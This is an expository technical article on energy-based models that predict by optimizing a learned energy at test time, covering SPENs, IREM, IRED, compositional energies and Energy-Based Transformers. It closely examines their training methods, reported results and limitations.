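# Energy-Based Models That Infer by Optimizing a Learned Energy at Test Time

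## Predicting by minimizing a learned energy

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that takes an input $x$ and a candidate answer $y$ and returns a single number, the energy $E(x, y)$, which is lower the better the candidate fits the input. To make a prediction, the model starts from some candidate, often random noise, and changes it step by step until the energy is low. The network's weights stay fixed during this search. Most neural networks instead pass the input through a fixed stack of layers and return an answer $y = f(x)$.

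Researchers have built puzzle solvers, language models and planners on this principle. They hope such a model can run many steps on a hard input and few on an easy one. The design also interests AI safety researchers because the trained model contains a search procedure, and both the procedure and the quantity it minimizes are explicit.

### The update rule

With only a few possible answers, the search is trivial. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, start from a model that sorts images into six categories: it computes six energies and picks the smallest. A model that restores damaged photographs cannot do this, since its candidates are all possible images. If the answer is a list of real numbers and the energy is smooth, though, gradient descent can do the searching:

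$$y \leftarrow y - \alpha \nabla_y E(x, y)$$

Here $\nabla_y E$ is the gradient, the direction in which the energy rises fastest as the candidate changes, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each application of the rule is one refinement step. Backpropagation, which normally computes how to change a network's weights, is used here to compute the gradient with respect to the answer. When the answer consists of yes/no labels, the model treats each label as a number between 0 and 1 during the search and rounds at the end.

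Ordinary prediction is a special case of minimizing an energy. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write its energy as $\|y - f(x)\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$. The only minimum is at $y = f(x)$, so one pass through the network finds it. In general, an energy can have several minima. Suppose the task is to give a square root of 4, and the training data contain 2 and −2 equally often. A network trained to minimize squared error will return the average, 0, which is wrong, but a learned energy can be low at both correct answers and high in between.

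*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) gives a second argument for training a model to score predictions rather than produce them directly. Checking a path through a maze is easier than finding one, and Gladstone and colleagues expect a learned check to generalize to larger mazes better than a learned solver would. But a learned energy only approximates a check, and only experiments can show how well the approximation holds outside the training data.

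### How many steps a search needs

A quadratic energy shows what governs the number of steps. Let $E = \tfrac{k}{2}(y - y^*)^2$, where $y^*$ is the right answer and $k$ is the curvature, a measure of how steeply the walls of the bowl rise. The gradient is $k(y - y^*)$. Putting it into the update rule and subtracting $y^*$ from both sides gives

$$y_{\text{new}} - y^* = (1 - \alpha k)(y - y^*)$$

so every step multiplies the error by $1 - \alpha k$. With curvature 1 in every direction and $\alpha = 0.5$, each step halves the error. Six steps leave 1.6% of it and seven leave 0.8%, however many dimensions the answer has.

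An energy with curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another is shaped like a long valley with steep sides. The old step size would multiply the error in the steep direction by −49 at every step, so the candidate would diverge. The search is stable only if $\alpha$ is below 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the first step removes all the error in the steep direction, but the error along the valley floor shrinks by just 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value. Even the best fixed step size, 2/101, needs 231 steps to reach that threshold.

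The shape of $E(x, \cdot)$ depends on $x$, so one network with one set of weights can produce a round bowl for one input and a narrow valley for the next. A search that runs until it settles will take seven steps on the first and hundreds on the second. The amount of computation can therefore vary with the difficulty of the input. However, the mathematics doesn't guarantee that problems that are hard in any other sense will have narrow valleys. Training has to produce that match, and an energy with badly chosen scales will need extra steps on easy inputs too.

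### Energy and probability

An energy also defines a probability for each candidate answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x, y))}{Z(x)}$$

If two candidates have energies 1 and 3, the first is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the sum of $\exp(-E)$ over every possible answer, or an integral if answers are continuous, and nobody can compute it when the possible answers are, for example, all images.

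A model that only has to return its best answer does not need the normalizing constant $Z(x)$. For a given input, $Z(x)$ is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it leaves their order unchanged, and the candidate with the lowest energy has the highest probability. LeCun and colleagues advise against probabilistic modeling wherever the application does not require it. For a decision, the correct answer must have the lowest energy, but the other energies can take any higher values. Dai and Du add that choosing the candidate with the lowest energy works even when $Z(x)$ is infinite, as long as a minimum exists.

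The drawback of this saving is that energies are not necessarily comparable across inputs. Since $-\log p = E + \log Z(x)$, and $Z$ changes from input to input, an answer with energy 3 on one puzzle is not necessarily more likely to be right than an answer with energy 5 on another. The model has to be trained for such comparisons as well if low energy is to be used as a sign of correctness across inputs.

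### From Hopfield networks to deep energies

Prediction by energy descent is older than deep learning. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of units that each take the value −1 or +1, with symmetric connection weights $W$ and the energy $E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}s^\top W s - b^\top s$. The units update one at a time, and no update raises the energy, so the network must eventually reach a stable state. When memories are stored at energy minima, these updates turn a corrupted pattern into a clean one. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, describes the same process in later memory networks as gradient descent from a query to the nearest stored pattern. He also describes the main fault of the classical version, which is that stored memories interfere and create stable states that blend two memories or resemble none of them. A low-energy candidate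 that is not a correct answer is called a spurious minimum, and learned energies have them too.

The 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues gave the field a common vocabulary. Most usefully, it distinguishes inference, which minimizes the energy over answers with the weights fixed, from learning, which minimizes a loss over the weights. The loss measures how good an energy function is.

In *Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, Belanger and McCallum (2015) used a deep network as the energy function and searched for the lowest-energy output with plain gradient descent. Their task was to assign several labels to one item when the labels depend on each other. Earlier models kept the search manageable by fixing in advance which labels could interact, whereas a structured prediction energy network (SPEN) learns the interactions from data.

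Belanger and McCallum also tested the SPEN on artificial data with 16 labels in four blocks of four, with exactly one label switched on in each block. After training on 1,500 examples, the SPEN reached an F1 score (which balances missed labels against false ones, with 100 as perfect) of 91.5, compared with 81.6 for an ordinary three-layer feed-forward network. With 15,000 examples, the scores were 96.7 and 96.3. Given enough data, the ordinary network could satisfy these rigid constraints, contrary to what Belanger and McCallum had expected. The energy therefore helped here only by reducing the amount of training data needed, partly because the designers had shaped the energy network with the constraint in mind. The search was also slow. On Bibtex, a standard benchmark for multi-label tagging, the SPEN took 1.2 seconds to label the 2,515 test items, while the ordinary network took 0.0025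 seconds.

### Contrastive and unrolled training

Training must put the right answer at a low energy relative to everything else. A loss that only lowered the energy of correct answers would fail, because an energy that is equally low everywhere would satisfy it. Contrastive training therefore lowers the energy of correct answers and raises that of wrong ones. The wrong answer that most needs raising is the one with the lowest energy, since that is what the search would return. The first SPENs used a loss built on this idea:

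$$\max_{y'} \big[\Delta(y, y') + E(x, y) - E(x, y')\big]_+$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $y'$ ranges over the alternatives, $\Delta$ counts the labels on which $y$ and $y'$ differ, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The loss is zero when the energy of every wrong answer exceeds that of the correct one by a margin that grows with the number of wrong labels. Computing the weight update requires only first derivatives of the energy at two points.

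The weakness of this method is that finding $y'$ requires its own search. If that search misses a wrong answer with low energy, the loss is zero and the weights do not change. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (Belanger, Yang and McCallum, 2017) reports that this training was unstable and hard to tune on anything more complex than the original labeling tasks. Contrastive methods that need less compute collect wrong answers by taking a short random walk from the correct one. Dai and Du point out that such walks rarely visit low-energy regions far from the data, so training does not correct the energy there. Gladstone and colleagues consider the whole family of methods limited because the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with the dimension of the answer, and training cannot raise the energy of all of them.

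Unrolled training runs a fixed number of refinement steps, compares the final candidate with the right answer, and passes the error back through every step to the weights. It doesn't need examples of wrong answers. Belanger and colleagues, who applied the method to SPENs, credit Justin Domke with introducing it in 2012.

This is where second derivatives come in. The loss compares the final candidate with the correct answer, and that comparison contains no weights. As Francesco Innocenti's note *Energy-based Transformers* (2025) explains, the weights affect the loss only through the search, so the program cannot treat the final candidate as a constant. After one step the candidate is $y_1 = y_0 - \alpha\, \partial E / \partial y$. Changing a weight $w$ changes $y_1$ by $-\alpha\, \partial^2 E / \partial w\, \partial y$, which is a derivative of a derivative. After two steps the effect of the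 weight is

$$\frac{dy_2}{dw} = \Big(1 - \alpha \frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial y^2}\Big)\frac{dy_1}{dw} - \alpha \frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial w\, \partial y}$$

with the second derivatives taken at $y_1$. On the quadratic energy, the bracket is the familiar $1 - \alpha k$. The factor that shrinks the error thus shrinks the training signal from early steps as well: when every step halves the error, the first of seven steps reaches the final loss with a weight of 1/64. Belanger and colleagues counter such fading by scoring every intermediate candidate, with more weight on later ones.

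For an answer of $n$ numbers, the full matrix of second derivatives has $n^2$ entries, but the program never has to build it. It needs only the product of that matrix with one vector, which it can approximate by computing the gradient at two nearby points and taking the difference. The computation per step grows in proportion to the size of the model, as in ordinary training. A naive implementation also uses more memory, because it keeps a copy of the energy network for each step.

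Unrolled training tunes the energy to one particular search. Belanger and colleagues found it important to use the same number of steps in training and testing. Some of their models did well with only three steps, though they concede that such a short search may not really be minimizing the energy. The loss is low whenever three steps from the usual starting point reach the right answer, even if that answer is not at a minimum and a fourth step would change it. Dai and Du caution more generally that training with a finite number of steps does not guarantee that a longer search improves the prediction.

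One way to make the energy reliable over a wider region is to add Langevin noise to each step:

$$y \leftarrow y - \alpha \nabla_y E(x, y) + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution. The idea comes from statistical physics. If the noise has variance $2\alpha$ and the steps are very small, the candidate ends up visiting each answer in proportion to $\exp(-E)$, so the search turns into a way of sampling from $p(y \mid x)$. Gladstone and colleagues use the noise more loosely, with its size as a free setting. Without it, they report, training mostly visits the direct paths down to the minimum, and the energy elsewhere stays poorly defined.

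### Spending more computation, and when to stop

A user with extra computation can run more optimization steps on one candidate, or run the search from several random candidates and keep the result with the lowest energy, which is energy-based selection. More steps help when a candidate is still moving slowly along the floor of a valley. If it has settled in a valley whose minimum is not the lowest, starting from other points can help. The quadratic energy above has only one minimum, so random restarts would help very little.

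Both methods assume that the right answer has the lowest energy. To distinguish a failed search from a bad energy, Belanger and McCallum compared the energy that the search reached with the energy of the true answer. On Bibtex, the search ended at a higher energy than the true answer about 8% of the time. In those cases the search failed, because it missed an answer with lower energy. When a wrong answer has lower energy than the right one, the learned energy is wrong, and searching harder only makes the search more likely to return the wrong answer.

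The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps, which suits unrolled training. The alternative is to stop at convergence, when the energy and the candidate have almost stopped changing. With such a rule on Bibtex, most examples converged after about 20 steps and the slowest took 41. Belanger and McCallum suspected that the slow examples were hard ones the model would get wrong anyway, so they tried stopping a whole batch once a set fraction of its examples had converged. This made prediction three times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

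A convergence rule can also stop the search too early, because steps can be small where the energy is nearly flat as well as near the answer. In the narrow valley with $\alpha = 0.01$, suppose the candidate starts at the same distance from the answer in both directions, and the rule is to stop when a step moves it by less than 1% of that distance. The search would stop after its second step, with 98% of the error along the valley floor remaining.

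### Terms for optimizers inside trained models

The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects the weights, normally the loss. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Its inner objective, or mesa-objective, is the criterion by which it chooses among its options, and this may differ from the base objective. A built-in optimizer is an optimization procedure that the designers wrote into the forward pass, the computation from input to output. An emergent optimizer is one that training produced in the weights without the architecture prescribing it.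 Descent on a learned energy is built in, but whether the energy itself counts as an inner objective is disputed.

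## IREM and IRED on puzzles harder than those in training

Two papers are the main source of the claim that extra refinement steps let an energy-based model solve problems harder than those in its training data. Du, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced IREM in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*. Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) replaced its training method to create IRED in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*.

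### How IREM learns its energy

In IREM, the input might be two lists of numbers and the candidate answer their sum. Du and colleagues train it by unrolling five refinement steps from a random start, with the squared error of the final candidate as the loss. As a shortcut, they pass the error back through only the last step. On a shortest-path task, this reduced memory use by two thirds and slightly lowered the test error, from 0.0287 to 0.0274.

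As with other unrolled training, a longer search at test time can make the answer worse. IREM counters this with a replay buffer, which stores candidates from earlier training searches so that some new searches can start from them instead of from noise. A candidate drawn from the buffer three times has gone through 20 steps in total, although each training search has at most five. Removing the buffer raised the shortest-path error from 0.0287 to 0.0491.

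At test time the search runs until the energy stops changing. Du and colleagues tuned the step size so that the energy fell smoothly, and harder problems needed smaller steps. This fits the quadratic example, where descent on a steeper energy is stable only with a smaller step size. Some of the extra steps on hard problems therefore only make up for the smaller step size.

The paper supports the design with an argument about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three terms. An energy that counts the unsatisfied clauses is quick to compute. Finding values that bring the count to zero takes exponential time in the worst case, if a common conjecture called the exponential time hypothesis holds. A network that solves 3-SAT in one pass would therefore have to grow exponentially with the problem, while a network that computes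 the energy would not. But the search for a solution would still take exponential time in the worst case, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. By this argument, the energy is easier to represent than the solution, but gradient descent may not be able to find its minimum.

### IREM on larger numbers and larger graphs

The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better. The baselines were a one-pass network and three networks that apply a learned update repeatedly.

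| Task | Training problems | Harder problems | IREM, training difficulty | IREM, harder | Best baseline, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two lists of 400 numbers | Entries from −1 to 1 | Entries from −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.0003 | 0.0021 | 0.1577 |
| Shortest paths | 2–10 nodes | 15 nodes | 0.0274 | 0.0464 | 0.1083 |
| Which nodes are connected | 2–10 nodes | 15 nodes | 0.1424 | 0.2171 | 0.2766 |
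| Filling in half of a 20×20 matrix | Smaller entries | Larger entries | 0.0183 | 0.2074 | 0.2102 |
| Inverting a 20×20 matrix | Well-conditioned | Less well-conditioned | 0.0108 | 0.2083 | 0.2123 |

Addition is the clearest success. Answering zero for every harder sum would give an error of about 4.2, so an error of 0.0021 is close to a full solution. On the two matrix tasks, IREM's error grew 11-fold and 19-fold on the harder problems, where IREM beat the best baseline by less than 2%. Larger numbers in the harder answers explain part of that growth, but the matrix results are weak evidence for generalization.

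The graph baselines were also weak. In another task, the networks only had to copy each edge's value from input to output. The values were uniform between −1 and 1, so always answering zero would give an error of 0.33. The best baseline had an error of 0.30, and IREM had an error of 0.002. Du and colleagues attribute the baselines' failure to their small size, which forces them to copy the edges a few at a time. Some of IREM's advantage on graphs may also come from a difference in architecture. Its energy network received each candidate value next to the corresponding input edge, while the baselines had to reconstruct edge values from node features.

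IREM's error kept falling when it ran for more than the five steps used in training, especially on harder problems, while several baselines got worse when they ran longer. When IREM removed noise from photographs, results improved for up to 30 steps at a noise level of 65, which was higher than any in training, and for up to 100 steps at level 75. At level 75, IREM reached a signal-to-noise score of 23.4, compared with 18.6 for the best baseline. At level 45, which was in the training data, the scores were almost equal, at 26.5 and 26.6.

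### IRED's energies, from smooth to sharp

IREM had trouble with discrete answers such as the digits of a Sudoku, and passing errors through the search made training slow and unstable. IRED addresses both problems by borrowing from diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data by removing a little noise at a time. It learns ten energies for each problem, each tied to a noise level $\sigma_k$. For each one, training shrinks the right answer $y^*$ slightly and adds noise:

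$$\tilde{y} = \sqrt{1 - \sigma_k^2}\; y^* + \sigma_k \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a normal distribution. The first training signal acts on the gradient, through the loss $\|\nabla_y E_k(x, \tilde{y}) - \epsilon\|^2$. Suppose the right answer is 1, the noise level is 0.6 and the draw is 0.5. The noisy answer is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$, and training pushes the gradient there toward 0.5. A refinement step of size 0.6 moves the candidate from 1.1 to 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 to undo the shrinking gives 1. Training never has to run a search, because the loss involves the gradient at a single point.

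If 1 is the only right answer, the ideal gradient at any candidate $y$ is $(y - 0.8)/0.6$, the slope of a quadratic bowl with curvature $1/0.6$. At noise level $\sigma_k$ the curvature is $1/\sigma_k$, so less noise makes the bowl steeper. When there are several right answers, enough noise merges their minima. In the earlier example with the square roots 2 and −2, the ideal energy has a single minimum, at 0, when the noise level is above about 0.89, and two minima below that level. IRED starts its search on the smoothest energy, which has few poor local minima where it could get stuck, and uses the result as the starting point for the next, sharper energy.

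The second training signal compares energy values. Training on gradients shapes the energy around the right answer, but some distant wrong answer could still have a lower energy. IRED therefore adds contrastive training, using wrong answers that are easy to produce. It corrupts the right answer to make a wrong one, adds the same noise to both, and applies the loss $\log(1 + e^{E^+ - E^-})$, where $E^+$ is the energy of the right answer and $E^-$ that of the wrong one. The loss is 0.13 if the right answer's energy is lower by 2 and 2.13 if it is higher by 2.

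In IRED's algorithm, the user chooses a number $T$, and the search runs $T$ steps on each of the ten energies. It rejects any step that would raise the energy, so a candidate at a minimum stays there while the loop runs its remaining steps. Du and colleagues describe IRED as adapting the number of steps to the difficulty of the problem, but the user makes this adaptation by choosing a larger $T$ for a harder set of problems.

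### Sudoku with fewer clues and paths through larger graphs

The Sudoku training puzzles had 31 to 42 digits filled in, and the harder test puzzles had 17 to 34. IRED solved 99.4% of test puzzles like those in training and 62.1% of the harder ones. A recurrent relational network, which applies a learned update repeatedly, solved 99.8% of the puzzles like those in training but only 28.6% of the harder ones. On the harder puzzles, IREM solved 24.6%, an ordinary diffusion model 10.3%, and SAT-Net, a network with a logic solver built in as a layer, 3.2%. Du and colleagues found that some of IRED's failures were spurious minima, boards that broke the rules but had a lower energy than the correct solution.

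The path-planning task was to find the shortest path from a start to a goal in a graph. The training graphs had 15 nodes and the harder ones had 25. A path counted as a success if its first move led closer to the goal, even if the rest was wrong. IRED succeeded on 92.6% of the smaller graphs and 91.9% of the larger ones, IREM on 90.4% and 88.4%, and the diffusion model on 45.2% and 46.9%. Since the diffusion model also did no worse on larger graphs, the ability to handle them cannot come from energy minimization. Du and colleagues credit the graph encoder that all three systems shared.

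### How much the extra steps contribute

To separate the parts of the method, Du and colleagues added them one at a time. These are the results on the harder problems:

| Version of IRED | Sudoku solved | First move correct | Matrix-inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy updates, as in a diffusion model | 35.0% | 80.4% | 0.2223 |
| Gradient descent, one step per energy | 45.1% | 79.1% | 0.2135 |
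| Several steps per energy | 59.7% | 87.9% | 0.2113 |
| Training on energy values as well | 62.1% | 91.9% | 0.2063 |

Running several steps per energy added 14.6 percentage points on Sudoku and 8.8 on path planning. These gains from computation at test time are the smaller part of IRED's lead over the diffusion model. The version in the first row, with no extra steps, was already 24.7 points ahead of that model on Sudoku and 33.5 ahead on path planning. The main difference between the two is that IRED follows the gradient of an energy, while the diffusion model's network outputs the update directly. So most of the lead in path planning, and almost half of it in Sudoku, seems to come from how the network represents the problem.

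On matrix inversion, increasing the total number of steps from 10 to 40 lowered the error on harder matrices by only about 2%, from 0.2110 to 0.2063. Du and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, which is hard to reconcile with an error still more than 20 times as high as on ordinary matrices.

### Adding up the energies of single constraints

IREM and IRED learn one energy for a whole problem, and nothing ensures that it stays accurate on larger problems. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, instead learn the energy of a single constraint and add up one copy for each constraint. A larger problem then needs more copies but no new training. Dai and Du describe such a sum as a logical "and" because it is low only where every part is low. They warn that separately trained energies have no common scale, so one may dominate the sum.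 Reusing the same network for every constraint largely avoids this problem.

Suppose a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, must be colored red or gray so that neighbors differ, and A is already red. The energy of an edge is 0 if its ends differ and 1 if they match. The sum over both edges is 0 if B is gray and C is red, 1 if both are gray, 1 if B is red and C is gray, and 2 if both are red. The correct coloring has the lowest sum, although the edge energy contains no information about chains.

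A fourth node, D, shows a drawback of this approach. The coloring red, gray, gray, red has one conflict, between B and C. Recoloring B moves the conflict to A–B, recoloring C moves it to C–D, and recoloring A or D adds a second conflict. No single change lowers the sum, yet red, gray, red, gray has energy 0. The actual search adjusts real numbers rather than whole colors, but summed energies trap it in much the same way.

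Oarga and Du therefore refine up to 1,024 candidates in parallel. At each step, the algorithm draws a new set from the current candidates, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-E)$, then adds noise and takes a gradient step. This drops poor candidates along the way, whereas energy-based selection compares candidates only at the end.

Their first test was the eight-queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. They trained the energy on the eight rows of one solved board, so that it was low for a row with exactly one queen, and reused it for columns and diagonals. This rule is wrong for diagonals, which may be empty, but it still works because two queens on the same diagonal leave one more diagonal empty. With 1,024 candidates, 97 of 100 runs gave a valid board, compared with 41 for the best baseline, a diffusion-based solver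 trained on the same single board. With eight candidates, only 9 runs gave a valid board.

This success came on a small puzzle. Each run updated 1,024 candidates over 100 steps, for a total of about 100,000 updates. There are only 40,320 ways to place eight queens with one in each row and column, so a program could check them all with less computation.

On 3-SAT, Oarga and Du's method solved 91 of 100 problems with 20 variables, while NSNet, a neural solver built for this task, solved 58. With 50 variables, the scores were 43 and 37. The method learns an energy for a single clause and adds up copies of it, and the summed energy was then trained further on complete problems. Without that further training, it solved 57 of the 20-variable problems, about as many as NSNet, so its lead on those problems came from the further training.

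The graph coloring results give little support to the idea that more steps solve harder problems. On one family of graphs with 86 to 100 nodes, the method left an average of 44 conflicting edges with 20 steps, 54 with 50 steps and 43 with 1,000. The average number of conflicts was above zero for every family of graphs, though it was usually lower than the baselines'.

Almost all of these tasks are small and synthetic, with rules that a programmer could write down exactly. So are most later tests, including those of Energy-Based Reasoners on Sudoku, mazes and graph coloring, and those of CRAM, a small energy whose learned weights can be read. Crosswords are an exception, since no short formula can determine whether a word fits a clue. Oarga and Du trained an energy on clues and five-letter answers, then summed ten copies of it to fill a 5×5 grid. Over 20 puzzles, this method got 80.4% of the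 letters and 50.5% of the words right, compared with 78.0% and 60.0% for a language model that searched through a tree of partial solutions.

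## How Energy-Based Transformers work

An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) predicts text, video and photographs by optimizing a learned energy, since nobody could write down the rules of a correct answer for such data. Gladstone and colleagues released the design in July 2025 and gave a talk on it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The network that computes the energy is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Its attention layers let each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. An EBT takes a context and a candidate prediction and returns one number, the energy of the pair, whereas an ordinary transformer takes only the context and returns a prediction.

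For text, the context is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the candidate is a probability distribution over the next token. The model represents this distribution as 50,277 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, which start as random noise. A softmax turns the numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling them to add up to one. Another layer then converts the probabilities into a vector that the transformer can process. Gradient descent works here because probabilities, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. For example, one refinement step might shift some probability from "piano" to "dog".

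For video, the candidate is the next frame, which an image encoder with fixed weights has compressed to 3,136 numbers. It too starts as noise. To clean up a noisy photograph, the model starts its search from that photograph. Gladstone and colleagues explained in an online discussion that there is no separate context here, so the energy depends only on the picture.

### Training and inference, line by line

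The training algorithm handles each example as follows:

1. Draw a starting candidate $\hat{y}_0$ from a normal distribution.
2. Refine the candidate with $N$ steps of gradient descent on the energy, which gives $\hat{y}_N$.
3. Compare the final candidate $\hat{y}_N$ with the right answer. For text, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the candidate gives to the actual next token. For denoising, it is the squared error.
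4. Pass the loss back through all $N$ steps and update the weights.

The last line needs second derivatives, as all unrolled training does. The program uses a Hessian-vector product, which multiplies the matrix of second derivatives by one vector and takes about as much computation as another gradient. This avoids building the full matrix, which would have about 2.5 billion entries for a single text candidate.

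At inference, the model starts with $M$ candidates, refines each for $N$ steps, and selects the one with the lowest energy. With five candidates and three steps, a single token takes 15 gradient computations and five final energy computations. Language-model developers often choose among whole responses in a similar way, but they usually need a second model to score them.

Gladstone and colleagues train two versions, called System 1 and System 2 after psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. The algorithm above describes the System 2 version, which descends the same energy at every step. The System 1 version is easier to train. It computes a loss after every step and blocks the error from passing between steps. Its input also includes a marker for the step number, so each step descends a different energy. With two steps, a System 1 model takes one step on each of two energies, which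 is more like IRED's series of energies than a search that settles at the minimum of a single energy.

### Handling every position at once

Language models train efficiently because one pass over a text gives a prediction at every position. In an EBT the predictions are also inputs, which risks leaking the answer. For the text "The cat sat down", the EBT has to refine three candidates in one pass: one for "cat" given "The", one for "sat" given "The cat", and one for "down" given "The cat sat". The token "sat" is the answer to the second prediction and part of the context for the third. If the candidate for "sat" had access to the real "sat", the network could score the candidate by comparing the two, without learning anything about language.

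The decoder version of the EBT, which generates text from left to right, processes two sequences side by side, one of real tokens and one of candidates. Each real token attends only to itself and earlier real tokens, as in an ordinary language model. Each candidate attends to itself and to the real tokens before its position, but not to other candidates.

To do this quickly, the program first computes attention scores between all candidates and all real tokens in one matrix product. The row for the "sat" candidate then contains scores for "The", "cat", "sat" and "down". A mask removes "down", which lies in the future. The program overwrites the score for the real "sat" with the candidate's score against itself. Suppose the softmax then gives weights of 0.2 to "The", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.5 to the candidate. The output of the attention layer is

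$$0.2\,v_{\text{The}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{cat}} + 0.5\,\hat{v}_{\text{sat}}$$

where each $v$ is the vector of information that a position contributes. One matrix product gives the contributions of the real tokens for all rows. The program adds each candidate's own contribution separately, since it appears in only one row.

Keeping the candidates apart also simplifies the refinement step. The energy for "sat" does not depend on the candidate for "down", so the program can sum the energies of all positions and compute a single gradient. Each candidate's part of that gradient is the gradient of its own energy. A simpler implementation runs ordinary attention over both sequences with a custom mask, but it needs about twice as much computation.

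The bidirectional version lets every position attend to every other, and each refinement step updates the whole image at once. In denoising, the clean image is never an input, so the model can use standard attention without leaking it.

### What each regularizer is for

Most of the trained models take two or three refinement steps, so training directly shapes the energy only along very short paths. Gladstone and colleagues add four techniques to the System 2 version to make the energy reliable over a wider region.

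As in IREM, the replay buffer extends training to the later steps of a long search, near the energy minimum. Langevin noise makes energy-based selection more useful, but it also disturbs each search. In an ablation, extra steps alone gave a larger gain without the noise.

Training stops the search at random after two or three steps, so the candidate has to be right after the second step and still right after the third. The gradient near the answer must then be small. This makes it harder for the search to reach the right answer on its last step without that answer being a minimum of the energy.

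A random step size keeps the energy from fitting one exact path. Suppose a candidate is 1 away from the answer and the gradient is 0.2. A step size of 5 moves the candidate exactly to the answer, but a step size of 10 moves it 1 too far, and the next step must correct the overshoot. Training therefore favors an energy that slopes down toward the answer from both sides. This technique mattered the most of the four in the ablation. The step size has to vary between examples and positions, because using one random value for a whole batch made training converge poorly. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) randomizes both the number and the size of steps for the same reason.

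### Adaptive computation and uncertainty

An ordinary transformer applies the same number of layers to every token, however hard the token is to predict. Gladstone and colleagues contrast this with a person, who would spend longer on 57 × 63 than on 2 + 2. Language models can already use more computation by writing out intermediate reasoning, but each token of that reasoning still gets a fixed amount. An EBT can take more refinement steps on a single token.

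For text, gradient descent is unnecessary if the user only wants the most probable next token, because the program could compute the energy of all 50,277 tokens and pick the lowest. When a reader raised this point, Gladstone and colleagues agreed that it was one of the biggest limitations of the design. The limitation does not apply to video frames, which nobody can enumerate, or when the user wants the whole distribution.

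The second reason for the design is to measure uncertainty. A language model's probabilities show how sure it is of the next token, but a network that predicts video frames usually returns a frame without any measure of confidence. Gladstone and colleagues propose using the energy as that measure. In one of their videos, the energy was high while the scene was nearly empty, fell when a blue garment appeared, and rose again when the garment was gone.

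However, the loss doesn't enforce this pattern, because it depends on the energy only through the energy's gradient with respect to the candidate. Adding 100 to every energy for one input would leave the predictions and the loss unchanged, so training doesn't make energies comparable between inputs. The scale is also arbitrary, because multiplying all energies by 10 and dividing the step size by 10 gives the same predictions. The difference between two EBT energies therefore doesn't show how much more probable one candidate is, although Gladstone and colleagues call the energy an unnormalized probability.

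### Is a learned check easier than a prediction?

The main argument for the design is that a learned check should generalize better than a learned solver, as in the maze example. Gladstone and colleagues write that verifying an answer is exponentially easier than generating one, citing the IREM paper. But that paper's argument is about 3-SAT and doesn't extend to mazes, since a program can find a path through a maze by visiting each cell at most once.

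Results of this kind also assume an exact checker, but a learned energy makes mistakes. Suppose each search ends at the right answer with probability 0.5, at an ordinary wrong answer with probability 0.45, and at a spurious minimum with lower energy than the right answer with probability 0.05. Selecting the lowest-energy candidate among $M$ succeeds if at least one is right and none is spurious, which has probability $0.95^M - 0.45^M$. The success rate is 50% with one candidate, 70% with two and 60% with ten. With an exact checker, it would be 99.9% with ten, and adding candidates would never lower it.

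Gladstone and colleagues saw signs of this in EBTs trained on less text, where choosing among ten candidates sometimes gave worse predictions than choosing between two. They suspect that the larger set contained a bad candidate with low energy. The problem shrank as they trained on more text, which suggests that the energy better approximated a check.

They also argue that an EBT avoids the problem of a separate generator learning to exploit a verifier's mistakes, because one network both generates and verifies. This is partly right, since training runs the search and penalizes it for ending at a wrong answer, which corrects the mistakes that the search reaches but not those elsewhere. They themselves compare refinement to the generator in a generative adversarial network, which is trained to fool a second network that tells real data from fakes. Selection has a further weakness, because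 it compares energy values at separate candidates while the loss trains only gradients along the search paths. IRED addresses this with a contrastive loss on energy values, which EBTs lack.

It is also unclear what a model would verify in text, since a context rarely determines the next token the way a maze determines whether a path is correct. If "dog" follows a certain context 60% of the time and "cat" 40%, the best candidate is the distribution with exactly those probabilities. To score candidates exactly, the network would need the same probabilities that an ordinary language model has to output. Complexity theory therefore provides little support for the step from mazes to language. A learned score might still generalize better than a direct prediction, but this would have to be tested experimentally.

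### Costs and limits

An ordinary transformer with $P$ parameters uses about $6P$ arithmetic operations per token in training, $2P$ for the forward pass and $4P$ for the backward pass. The Hessian-vector product in an EBT adds another $4P$, and processing a candidate alongside every token doubles the total to $20P$. By this estimate from Gladstone and colleagues, training with one refinement step takes 3.3 times as much compute as ordinary training, and training a System 1 model with two steps takes 6.7 times as much. Inference requires no second derivatives, but each refinement step still requires a gradient computation that an ordinary transformer does not.

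Training is sensitive to its settings, especially the step size. Gladstone and colleagues used step sizes between 5 and 500 for text and 30,000 for video. A small step size requires large gradients to move the candidate far enough, and those gradients kept growing until training became unstable. Training with more than two or three steps also failed because of instability. In *Energy-based Transformers*, Francesco Innocenti is surprised that the training worked at all and says it took a non-trivial amount of tuning.

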